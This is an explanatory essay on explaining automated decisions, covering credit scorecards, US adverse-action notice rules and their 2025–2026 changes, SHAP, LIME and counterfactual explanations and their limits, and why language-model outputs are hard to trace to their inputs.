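People chose a scorecard's inputs in advance, and each input had a name. There were few enough inputs that a lender could write a sensible sentence for each.

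The scorecard also scores each factor separately and adds up the points. The applicant loses the same number of points for high balances whatever her payment history, so the shortfalls in each column of the table account for the whole gap between her total and the baseline. (In the last column, she makes up 3 of the 20 points through account age.) If the model instead penalized high balances only on accounts less than two years old, she would lose points because of the combination, and there would be no obvious way to divide the loss between her balances and the age of her accounts.

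All this led to one score, which the lender compared with a cutoff of 200. Whoever chose that cutoff could defend it by showing how often past borrowers with that score had failed to repay. The commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) describes this kind of check for scoring systems that use age as a factor. The lender must revalidate such a system regularly, for example by calculating the delinquency rate for each range of scores.

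The applicant saw none of that evidence, but a regulator could ask for it, because there was a specific number to ask about and a person who had approved that number.

### Complexity was no defence

Lenders have since adopted machine learning models that can use many more inputs and combine them in ways nobody specified. Some lenders derive reason codes for these models from SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among its inputs. In May 2022 the CFPB considered whether a lender must still give specific reasons when its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify them accurately.

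*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. A lender may not base credit decisions on an algorithm that prevents it from giving such reasons, and failing to understand its own model is no defence.

The circular also cited courts' explanation that the notices discourage discrimination, because lenders know they must give reasons, and help applicants improve their credit or correct a mistake. A guess at the reasons serves neither purpose. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model. Lenders must be able to validate that the approximation is faithful, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

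The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with the checklist. If an algorithm turned someone down because of her profession, the lender might tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" because people in her profession tend to earn less. The CFPB thought this would probably break the law, because the model had scored her profession and not her income.

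The CFPB's other example concerned cuts to existing credit lines. In a 2008 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit because they spent money at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. The CFPB wrote that "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason for such a cut, and that the customer might need to know the type of business, its location or what she had bought.

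This is in some tension with the rule that lenders need not describe how or why a factor mattered. The CFPB replied that lenders must be specific about the factor precisely because they can leave out how it mattered. That is reasonable, although a lender could argue that the regulation's own example, "length of residence", isn't very specific either.

### The withdrawal in May 2025

The CFPB withdrew both circulars within three years of issuing the first. On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew 67 guidance documents, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The CFPB's notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), lists both circulars among them.

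The CFPB gave general reasons for withdrawing the whole batch. It said that it would now issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back its enforcement, and that nobody had good grounds for relying on non-binding guidance. It also asserted that many of the documents misread the law, but it did not argue that these two did. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

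The statute requires lenders to give specific reasons. The commentary to Regulation B requires those reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored", and the notes to the sample forms forbid ticking the closest box. The circulars did not create these requirements, and none of the requirements has an exception for complex models, so a lender that can't explain its model is in much the same legal position as before.

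Lenders lost an official answer to some hard questions, including how far they must validate a SHAP-based explanation. The commentary's methods for choosing reasons depend on each factor having its own points, which many machine learning models don't provide. A lender could argue that its approximation is close enough, and the CFPB no longer has guidance that contradicts this argument.

Lenders also have less reason to fear the CFPB, which announced that it would limit its enforcement to what the statutes require. The CFPB noted that other bodies, including state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and the banking regulators, can still act.

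### What the April 2026 rule changed

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule changing Regulation B, effective 21 July. Its main changes were to remove liability for disparate impact, narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and restrict special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification.

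The rule did not change notices of reasons. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a highly critical analysis, lists them among the unchanged parts. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still contains the same instructions on accuracy and choosing reasons.

The rule affects what people can do with a reason once they have it. Suppose a lender's letters show that it often refuses people because of their rental history, and that this affects one ethnic group much more than others. Under the old Regulation B, the lender might have had to justify the practice even if it didn't intend to discriminate. Under the new one, a neutral factor is a problem only if the lender intends it to stand in for a protected characteristic. According to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as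 proxies for unfair lending practices.

The change may not last, because the National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, cautions that lenders may still face disparate-impact claims under state laws and, for housing, under the Fair Housing Act.

### Colorado and California

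Two states are about to add their own duties. Colorado's SB 26-189, which amends the state's earlier AI law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose clearly that they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They will also have to show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes.

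This would help an applicant with a mixed-up file. But if a model used 400 items, she couldn't tell from the list which ones mattered, so she would still need the federal statement of reasons.

PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that Colorado's Department of Law had adopted rules that expressly include loan servicing and debt collection in their definition of financial services. The state's duties could therefore cover some decisions for which the ECOA requires no reasons, such as which late borrowers a debt collector pursues first.

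California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decisionmaking in 2025, and these are also due to apply to businesses from January 2027. They are closer to the European model. Someone subject to a significant automated decision, such as one about a job or a home, can ask the business what it used the technology for, how the system's logic worked in their case and what the outcome was. The rules cover technology that fully or substantially replaces human decisionmaking, so a decision with real human involvement can fall outside them. They will probably matter less for lending than for hiring, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

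## Do SHAP and counterfactuals explain complex predictive models?

A lender can't find the reasons for a refusal by subtraction, as it can with a scorecard, if the effect of one factor in its model depends on another. A decision tree, for example, sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their card balances are above £5,000 and, if so, whether their oldest account is less than two years old. A random forest combines the predictions of many such trees.

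Researchers therefore developed post-hoc methods, in which software probes the model from the outside. The best-known are SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations.

### How SHAP divides a score

Suppose a model predicts an applicant's chance of default from two features, her card balances and the age of her accounts. It predicts 80% for her, and its average prediction for all applicants is 20%. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, assigns each feature a share of the 60-percentage-point difference.

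To do this, the software has to work out what the model would predict from only some of her features. It can't leave a box empty, so it keeps her own values for the known features, fills in the rest from other applicants' files, and averages the predictions. Suppose it gets these results:

- 0.20 with neither feature known
- 0.30 with only A known
- 0.40 with only B known
- 0.80 with both known

Alone, A adds 0.10 and B adds 0.20. Together they add 0.60, so half of the increase comes from the combination of high balances and new accounts and has to be divided between the two features. SHAP divides it using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a group's winnings among its members. The software adds the features one at a time in every possible order, then averages what each one added.

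| Order | Added by A (balances) | Added by B (account age) |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| B first, then A | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The two values add up to the full 0.60. In effect, each feature gets what it adds alone plus half of the 0.30 that comes from the combination.

For a model with d features, the value of feature j is:

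φ(j) = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of features other than j. |J| is the number of features in the set, and v(J) is the average prediction when only those features are known. The left-hand bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in J come before j. With two features, this share is ½ for each set. The right-hand bracket is how much the average prediction changes when j is added to the set. With 20 features, there are more than 500,000 sets for each feature, so software usually estimates the values.

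*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each SHAP value is the feature's contribution minus its average contribution. The card applicant who scored 185 points, when the average applicant scored 225, would get −22 for payment history, −17 for balances and −1 for account age. These are her shortfalls from the average applicant, one of the two baselines in the commentary to Regulation B. A lender that derives reason codes from SHAP extends this accepted method to models whose SHAP values are harder to interpret.

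In the two-feature example, the applicant's balances have a SHAP value of 0.25, but she cannot infer that clearing her cards would lower her predicted chance of default from 0.80 to 0.55. Replacing her balances with other people's lowers the average prediction to 0.40. Her balances therefore add 0.10 alone, 0.40 on top of her account age, and 0.25 on average over the two orderings. All three figures are correct, but she cannot use them to work out what the model would predict if she owed nothing, because the average prediction of 0.40 is taken over many other people's balances.

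### LIME and counterfactuals

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, estimates how a model's output responds to small changes in one applicant's data. The software makes many copies of her file with small random changes, runs them through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the explanation. A positive weight on income, for example, means that slightly higher incomes tend to raise the score for people like her. Because the changes are random, two runs can produce different weights for the same person.

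To produce a counterfactual explanation, software searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would change the model's decision. Somebody has to choose how to measure the size of a change, and it isn't obvious whether an extra £5,000 of income is a bigger change than one fewer missed payment.

Lawyers had good reasons to like counterfactual explanations. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that counterfactuals take little compute, work for any model and don't require anyone to inspect its inner workings. They are also easy to understand, since children learn to reason about what might have happened between the ages of about five and twelve. A company can provide one without disclosing its formula. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions as well as improve their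 chances of a favourable one. Paragraph 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet* allows a national court to accept a very similar kind of explanation.

### Following the advice

A counterfactual can be correct and still mislead the person who relies on it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she increase her balance to $14,000. She works out that if she raises her income to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34.

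Her plan assumes that having more than $14,000, or a higher income, can't hurt her, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. The bank never confirmed either assumption. Both would be safe with a simple scorecard that awards more points for higher savings and ignores age. But a random forest's approval region can be small and irregular, so the model might accept a 32-year-old with exactly $14,000 and refuse a 34-year-old with $14,500.

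The same paper concedes that a bank might never use such an erratic model. But the applicant can't tell from the letter whether her bank uses one.

### What does an explanation rule out?

In their paper on informativeness, Günther and colleagues turn this problem into a mathematical test. They ask whether the recipient can learn anything from an explanation about how the model treats other inputs, beyond what she could already work out from her own result.

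The recipient starts by knowing what kind of model it is, for instance a decision tree. Her own result rules out every tree that would have decided her case differently, and the explanation rules out those that would have come with a different explanation. If, for a random list of other applicants, the remaining trees can still produce every pattern of predictions that was possible before the explanation, she has learned nothing from the explanation about how the model treats those people.

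P is the set of models that fit her result, and E is the subset that also fits her explanation. The explanation is informative if, for a random list S, there is a positive probability that E can produce fewer patterns on S than P can. This is a low bar, because an explanation passes if it rules out anything at all about even a tiny group of nearly identical applicants. An explanation that fails is therefore seriously defective, but one that passes may still be useless.

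The test gives sensible results in simple cases. Suppose the explanation is the model's gradient, which is how steeply the score rises or falls with each feature at the applicant's position. If the applicant knows that the model is a straight-line formula, the gradient and her own score determine the whole model. If the formula may also contain wiggles too small to change any score noticeably, she learns nothing from the gradient, because a wiggle at her position could slope in any direction.

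The anchors method explains a prediction with a rule, such as "income below £20,000 and two missed payments", and gives the share of people matching the rule who get the same result.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree | Functions whose gradient is bounded and can't change too fast; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
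| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth, and sums of such trees for single features | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor that holds for only some of the people it covers | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor that holds without exception | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that is merely nearby | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions that can't change too fast, if the recipient also learns the counterfactual's score |
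| Counterfactual that is truly the nearest | – | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions |

The depth of a decision tree is the maximum number of tests it applies to an input before giving an output. The paper has no theorem specifically about LIME, but it treats LIME as a variant of the gradient and says that many of the negative results also apply to such variants.

The result for SHAP is the most surprising, because SHAP uses predictions from all over the data. The result holds because the applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and its predictions for inputs that share at least one exact value with hers. A tree with no limit on its number of questions can put every other person on the list into a tiny compartment of their own, then accept or refuse them in any combination without changing her SHAP values.

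The proof assumes that values vary continuously, so that two people almost never match exactly. In real credit files, thousands of people share the value "no missed payments", so the theorem doesn't directly apply to such features. It still gives reason for caution about income, balances and other finely graded amounts.

A counterfactual explains more if it is the nearest one, meaning that no smaller change would have reversed the decision. Everyone who differs from the applicant by less than that change then gets the same result as her. But practical software searches for a close alternative without guaranteeing that it is the closest. A counterfactual without that guarantee shows only how the model treats one hypothetical person.

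These failures occur even when the provider means well and computes everything exactly. They also hold for any finite number of explanations (provided that any anchors don't overlap), so a regulator who collects a thousand refusal letters still can't be certain that the model doesn't misbehave elsewhere. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many letters could show that misbehaviour is improbable, which would probably be enough for a regulator.

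The theorems also don't show that the explanations are false. "You were refused because your score was below the cutoff" is faithful but fails the test because it only restates the result. Since the test concerns what the recipient knows, a bank can make its explanations informative by using a shallow decision tree and telling customers so. That alone may not help customers much, because a tree with up to 20 questions per decision can have over a million compartments and still count as limited. The proofs cover only data in tables, and the paper leaves text and language models to future research.

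### Disagreement and manipulation

Different methods often give different explanations for the same decision. Günther and colleagues cite several studies which found that explanations vary widely between methods and with the settings of a single method. Some of this variation is harmless, as with the three correct figures for card balances. But a refusal letter lists only a few reasons, and a lender that can choose between methods can also choose which reasons appear.

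A developer can also choose a model for its explanations. The same literature review cites work on searching many possible models for one whose explanations always look harmless.

Others have shown how to manipulate the explanation software itself. SHAP fills in missing features from other people's files, so it regularly tests the model on people who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 25-year-old credit card. Real applications never show what the model does in such cases. Günther and colleagues prove, for a simple example in which two features are always equal, that changing a model's predictions only for impossible combinations can change its SHAP values without changing any real prediction. A dishonest lender could in principle use this to make an embarrassing feature look unimportant.

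Further work cited in the paper indicates that auditors would struggle to detect this from the explanations alone. The CFPB's withdrawn warning about validating post-hoc explanations therefore looks well founded.

Counterfactuals can be used to mislead in a simpler way, because a refusal usually has many correct counterfactual explanations and the decision-maker can choose which to give. Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, a rejected job applicant who would have got the job if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. An employer would naturally prefer to tell him about the experience. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this kind of selection, which requires no false statement, "explanation hacking".

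Kenji can't protect himself by asking for one extra counterfactual. A model might still reject him if he were a white man or a woman of his own race, but accept him if he were a white woman. To rule out discrimination, someone would have to check every combination of changes to the features that the employer may not use. With ten such features and only one alternative for each, there are 1,023 combinations.

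### Can an explanation overturn a decision?

People often hope to spot a model's mistakes by combining an explanation with common sense. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would slightly increase an applicant's chance of approval. That seems backwards, so the model has probably made a mistake, and she might want to challenge the refusal on that ground.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that such explanations aren't enough to show that a decision is wrong. LIME describes how the model behaves for cases close to a loan applicant's, so a mistake it reveals may affect somebody with a slightly different file while the decision about her is right. They prove similar results for counterfactuals, which can conflict with the intuition that similar people should be treated alike, and for anchors, which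 can conflict with a person's view of what counts as a sufficient reason. Even when the intuition is correct, the conflict shows only that there is an error "somewhere" nearby. Most models have such an error, and a bank could admit this without changing its decision.

The intuition may also be wrong. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old can have almost identical records, but only the 18-year-old can legally sign a loan agreement.

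Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify overturning a decision by the lender's own standards, one of which is evidence that the data were incorrect. If an applicant proves that a missed payment on her file belongs to somebody else, and the model accepts her once the bank corrects the file, the bank can defend the refusal only by rejecting its own model's result.

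Another is that equally good models can disagree. A bank could train many models on the same data that predict defaults about equally well, and which one it uses may depend only on a random number used at the start of training. Suppose that of ten such models, six would refuse her and four would accept her. Whichever decision is right, at least four of the ten are wrong about her. If the bank had no good reason to prefer the model it chose, the chance that it chose a wrong one was at least 40%.

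She could also offer evidence that the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better job. A professor who suspects a student of cheating would look at the student's handwritten drafts, but a model with a fixed list of features cannot take them as input.

SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals provide none of this evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues think that people arguably already have a right to this evidence under the GDPR, and that a company which supplies only standard explanations shouldn't be considered compliant with the right to contest. This seems right for incorrect data, since people can already obtain their own data under Article 15. Requiring a bank to train nine rival models and report their predictions would go further, and *Dun & Bradstreet* didn't require that.

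Their conclusion is also narrower than their title suggests, because they deliberately set aside discrimination, where a counterfactual can be most powerful. If Kenji learns that he would have got the job had he been white, with everything else unchanged, he can demand a review without knowing anything else about the model. Huang and Grote hold that evidence should count if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to reverse the decision. By that standard some counterfactuals are very useful, but the company that would have to disclose them has little reason to do so.

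An ordinary reason code gives people even less information they can use. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes an applicant who is told "insufficient credit history" and can neither verify the assessment nor compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. The letter she receives may be lawful and accurate, but it gives her no evidence she could use to challenge the decision.

### What the law wants from these methods

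Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer observe in *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) that technical researchers tend to treat transparency as an end in itself, while the law uses it as one of several means of protecting wider values. An explanation method can therefore do well on a technical benchmark without helping anyone exercise a legal right.

There is also no single legal standard for explanations. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya et al., 2024) examined fields including data protection, fiduciary duties and product liability, and concluded that each needs explanations with different properties. It found that existing methods didn't fully meet any of these needs, and were especially weak on correctness and on estimating how confident one can be in an explanation. Three of the researchers published a systematic review in 2026 of what its title calls the "law-XAI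 translation gap" (XAI means explainable AI).

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed legal experts SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which are closely related to counterfactuals, for an automated decision on a bank customer's credit application. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the study did not establish that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. It was small, with nine usable questionnaires and six interviews. But the participants specialized in law and AI, and an ordinary bank customer is unlikely to find the same explanations easier to understand.

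A more favourable result comes from Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They rated ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, decided which of these properties each part of the AI Act requires, and combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. SHAP came first for all three groups of provisions:

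- 0.80 for Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision
- 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, on instructions for use and human oversight
- 0.76 for Article 11 and Annex IV, on technical documentation

By the same formula LIME gets only 0.40 for Article 86, mainly because its results are unstable and easy to manipulate.

The ratings are expert judgements that compare the ten methods with each other, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that SHAP meets 80% of the legal requirements. The researchers had ChatGPT draft the ratings, then changed every one after checking the literature, and they warn that the scores don't prove compliance. SHAP gets full marks for including relevant features and leaving out irrelevant ones, which fits its mathematics. But those marks measure whether the values reflect the model, and an explanation can reflect the model perfectly and still fail the informativeness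 test. A company could reasonably use this ranking to choose SHAP over LIME, but the ranking would be a poor defence against a customer who complains that she couldn't understand or use the result.

### How far explanation worked

Defenders can fairly say that critics expect too much of these methods. Günther and colleagues call post-hoc explanations useful heuristics for exploring data and debugging software. If SHAP indicates that a credit model relies heavily on the application number, a developer can investigate and find the fault, and a false alarm takes her only an afternoon to check. Huang and Grote report a broader objection, that a right to explanation holds algorithms to a stricter standard than traditional decision-making. This objection has some merit, because people are often wrong about their own reasons. But an applicant can ask a loan officer a follow-up question or show her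 a new document, and can't do either with a list of SHAP values.

The most constructive reply is to say how far each explanation can be trusted, which is the purpose of the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose. They trained a decision tree on an old German credit dataset and wrote a card for an applicant without savings. The card advises her to open a savings account and put at least 100 Deutschmarks in it. It also says that her housing doesn't matter, but that the advice no longer holds if she opens a checking account and may not hold if she changes jobs. The warning about the checking account is odd enough to make a reader wonder about the model, and an ordinary counterfactual would have left it out.

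The card makes the lender responsible for finding these limits, which is sensible because only the lender has the model. If the model is very jagged, an honest lender would have to state on the card that the advice holds almost nowhere. Some researchers would rather abandon post-hoc explanation and use either models that people can read directly or what *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) calls "justifiable AI".

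Huang and Grote, like Freiesleben and colleagues, also suggest letting applicants change their data a limited number of times and see the result. The 32-year-old could enter her age as 34, her income as $55,000 and her balance as $14,500, and learn whether the current model would accept her, without needing to know how it treats anyone else. Kenji could change his race and see whether the decision changes. The bank might still replace the model before she reapplies. Companies also worry that such access would expose proprietary information, which is one reason to limit the number of attempts.

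Before generative models, the quality of an explanation depended mostly on how simple the model was. Explanations worked well for models that add up a few named factors, although the choice of baseline remained a problem. They could work for shallow trees and other restricted models if the lender also stated the explanation's limits. For a large, unrestricted model, a lender could usually make a true statement about one applicant, but the applicant couldn't check it or safely apply it to her next application.

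Even then, the bank had a fixed list of features and a single score. If an applicant disputed a missed payment, an employee could remove it from the input, rerun the model and see immediately whether the decision changed.

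## Why is a language model's output harder to trace to its input?

Suppose an employer pastes an applicant's CV into a language model's prompt and adds the question "Should this applicant be interviewed?" The reply begins with "No" and mentions a lack of recent experience. Changing one input and rerunning the model, which was easy with a credit model, reveals much less here because of how a language model produces text.

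### From a CV to an answer

Software first splits the prompt into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while an unusual surname may become several fragments. Suppose the question and the CV come to 300 tokens. For each token, the model then looks up a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, which mix in information from other tokens. The main mixing step is called attention. For each token, a layer computes three new vectors, the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of the tokens before it, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. Atakishiyev and colleagues give the formula:

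Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a query. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. After many layers, the vector for "lead" in "team lead" is very different from the one for "lead" in "removed lead paint".

From the final vector of the last token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

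p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.4 at temperature 1, the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.55 at temperature 2.

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again for the next token. It repeats this until the model outputs a marker that ends the reply. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, which Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, write as:

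P(y | x) = ∏ P(y(t) | y(1), …, y(t−1), x), for t = 1 to L

If each token in a 200-token reply had a probability of 0.9, the whole reply would have a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Even a fairly predictable model will therefore hardly ever write the same long reply to the same prompt twice.

### Tokens are not features

A token's meaning depends on the tokens around it, so deleting one can change the sense of the others, whereas "missed payments" in a credit file means the same thing for every applicant. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". If the software blanks out "never", the model's rating of the review changes from positive to negative. Methods such as SHAP that score each word separately give positive credit to both "never" and "fails". An employer who received this kind of explanation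 might wrongly conclude that the word "fails" improves a CV on its own.

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that simple transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can't work like a scorecard except in trivial cases. A scorecard for text would give each word some points and add them up, so "excellent excellent excellent" would score more than "excellent". But attention averages the words' vectors, and the average of three identical vectors is the same vector, so repeating the word doesn't change the output. The basic proof covers a one-layer network and ignores word order, but experiments with common language models confirmed the mismatch. Software can still compute SHAP values for such a model, but they don't reliably predict what happens when several words change at once.

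The number of tokens also makes the output harder to trace. Exact SHAP values depend on the model's output for every subset of the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a credit model with 14 columns, which have 16,384 subsets. Because the model consists of decision trees, a shortcut gives the exact values without evaluating every subset. A 300-token prompt has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, and there is no such shortcut. The survey lists preferred methods for tables, images and text classifiers, but for large language models it gives "N/A" and calls the problem open.

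Grouping the tokens reduces the number of subsets. If the employer divides the CV into ten parts, there are only 1,024. But somebody has to choose the parts, and if "work history" is one of them, the applicant won't learn which job counted against her.

Another approach is to try only some of the subsets. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) hid random selections of words or sentences from a model, recorded how its output changed, and fitted a simpler model to the results. The paper then tested how well the simpler model predicted the effect of hiding other selections. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. SHAP had scored below 0 in earlier tests on long inputs.

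Their own method accounts for words that act together, and its explanations were about 15 to 25% more faithful on average than those of a method that scores each word separately. Its predecessor needed about 20,000 model runs to explain one output from 100 pieces of input, and the new method needs about a tenth as many. An employer could perhaps run the model 2,000 times to answer one complaint, but probably not for every rejected applicant.

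### What replaces a missing word?

All these methods have to run the model on a CV with something missing. For a credit file, SHAP fills the gap with values from other applicants. But deleting words from a CV leaves broken text, and the model's output for that text may reveal little about how it processed the original.

*LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent text, and reports more stable and plausible explanations than random deletion produces. However, the explanation then depends on the replacement text. If the software replaces a two-year career break in the CV with "two years as a team leader", the break will look very damaging, but if it writes "two years of unemployment", the break may look harmless. Lenders faced the same problem when choosing a baseline for a scorecard, but they could at least use an average.

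It is also hard to tell which method works best. One common test removes the words a method marked as important and checks whether the output changes. Another keeps only those words and checks whether the output stays the same. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, showed that existing versions of these tests can favour a method merely because it gives words higher scores on average, which leaves more of the text in place. They corrected for this and compared several methods on Llama and Mistral models with seven to eight billion parameters. Their own method did well when they removed the important words, but no method was consistently best when they kept only those words.

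### Which part of the answer needs explaining?

SHAP can divide a credit model's output among the model's inputs directly because that output is already a number. A language model's 200-word reply first has to be turned into a number, and there are several ways to do this.

| What to measure | How | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the reply starts with "No" | Read the probability of that token | Ignores everything after the first word |
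| The chance of the original reply, word for word | Multiply the probabilities of its tokens | Treats the same advice in other words as a different reply |
| Closeness in meaning to the original reply | Have another model turn both replies into vectors and compare them | May rate "invite her" and "don't invite her" as similar |

Kang and colleagues apply a version of the word-for-word measure to generated text. Rauba and colleagues illustrate its weakness with two replies. One says that targeted radiation therapy "is suggested", and the other says "We suggest" it. Both give a patient the same advice, but the model assigns them different probabilities.

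Measures of meaning also have faults. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) traces individual sentences of a model's output to sentences in the prompt. Word-matching methods scored better on one measure of similarity because the passages they selected shared words with the output. The choice of measure can therefore determine which explanation looks faithful.

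Each new token also depends on the words the model has already written. After writing "No", the model continues with text likely to follow a "No". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore traces each generated token to all the tokens before it, including those in the reply. The phrase "too little recent experience" may depend mostly on the "No" before it, and an explanation that covers only the CV would miss this.

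### The role of chance

Suppose the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.4, and the software drew "No". If the employer runs the same prompt twice, the probability that the two answers differ is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%.

A correct counterfactual explanation would be that the applicant's CV didn't need to change, because running the model again would probably have produced a different result. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, people can demand an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to their data, which in her case included a random draw. A credit model's prediction about a borrower may be just as uncertain, but the model compares its score with a cutoff and gives the same result every time.

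SHAP assumes that the model gives a fixed output for each subset of the input. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, proved that if the software draws a new answer from the model each time, the contributions are no longer guaranteed to add up to the total. If the software stores the first answer for each subset and reuses it, they add up again, but the researchers warn that this can make the model look less random than it is. They tested several ways of computing the values by asking GPT-4.1 mini to diagnose patients from lists of symptoms.

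Rauba and colleagues compare whole sets of answers instead. Their software replaces a word in the prompt with a similar one, runs the original and changed prompts many times, and tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than the usual variation between runs. In one of their examples, a model's legal advice appropriately depended on the alleged crime, but in another it depended on the person's name, which was irrelevant. An employer could use this method to check whether an applicant's name affects the recommendation. But a full check of a 300-token prompt would take 30,000 runs, with five replacements for each token and 20 runs per replacement.

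The employer could also make the decision itself more stable by running the prompt 101 times and taking the majority answer. If each run has a 0.6 probability of returning "Yes", the majority answer would be "Yes" about 98% of the time.

### Different answers at temperature zero

A simpler remedy is to set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that this should make the output fixed, "at least theoretically". In practice, the same prompt can still produce different text.

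The cause is that computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), such differences in the last digit can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks first. After that, the rest of the reply can differ completely.

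*The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an explanation from Horace He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, for why the order of addition can change between runs. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware adds up the numbers. An applicant's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time. When He's team asked one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, they got 80 different replies, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

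Most of these differences are harmless and will rarely change a clear-cut answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities on several kinds of chip and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Borderline applicants are therefore the most likely to have their result changed, and they also have the best reason to dispute a decision.

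Engineers can fix this. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against making models deterministic, acknowledges that special software already produces identical outputs across repeated runs and different batches. With such software, the employer could reproduce the "No", which would make experiments on the prompt much cleaner but wouldn't show why the model produced it.

### Wording and hidden inputs

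The employer's wording is also part of the input. "Should this applicant be interviewed?" and "Is there any reason to reject this applicant?" are both reasonable questions, but they may lead to different recommendations for the same CV.

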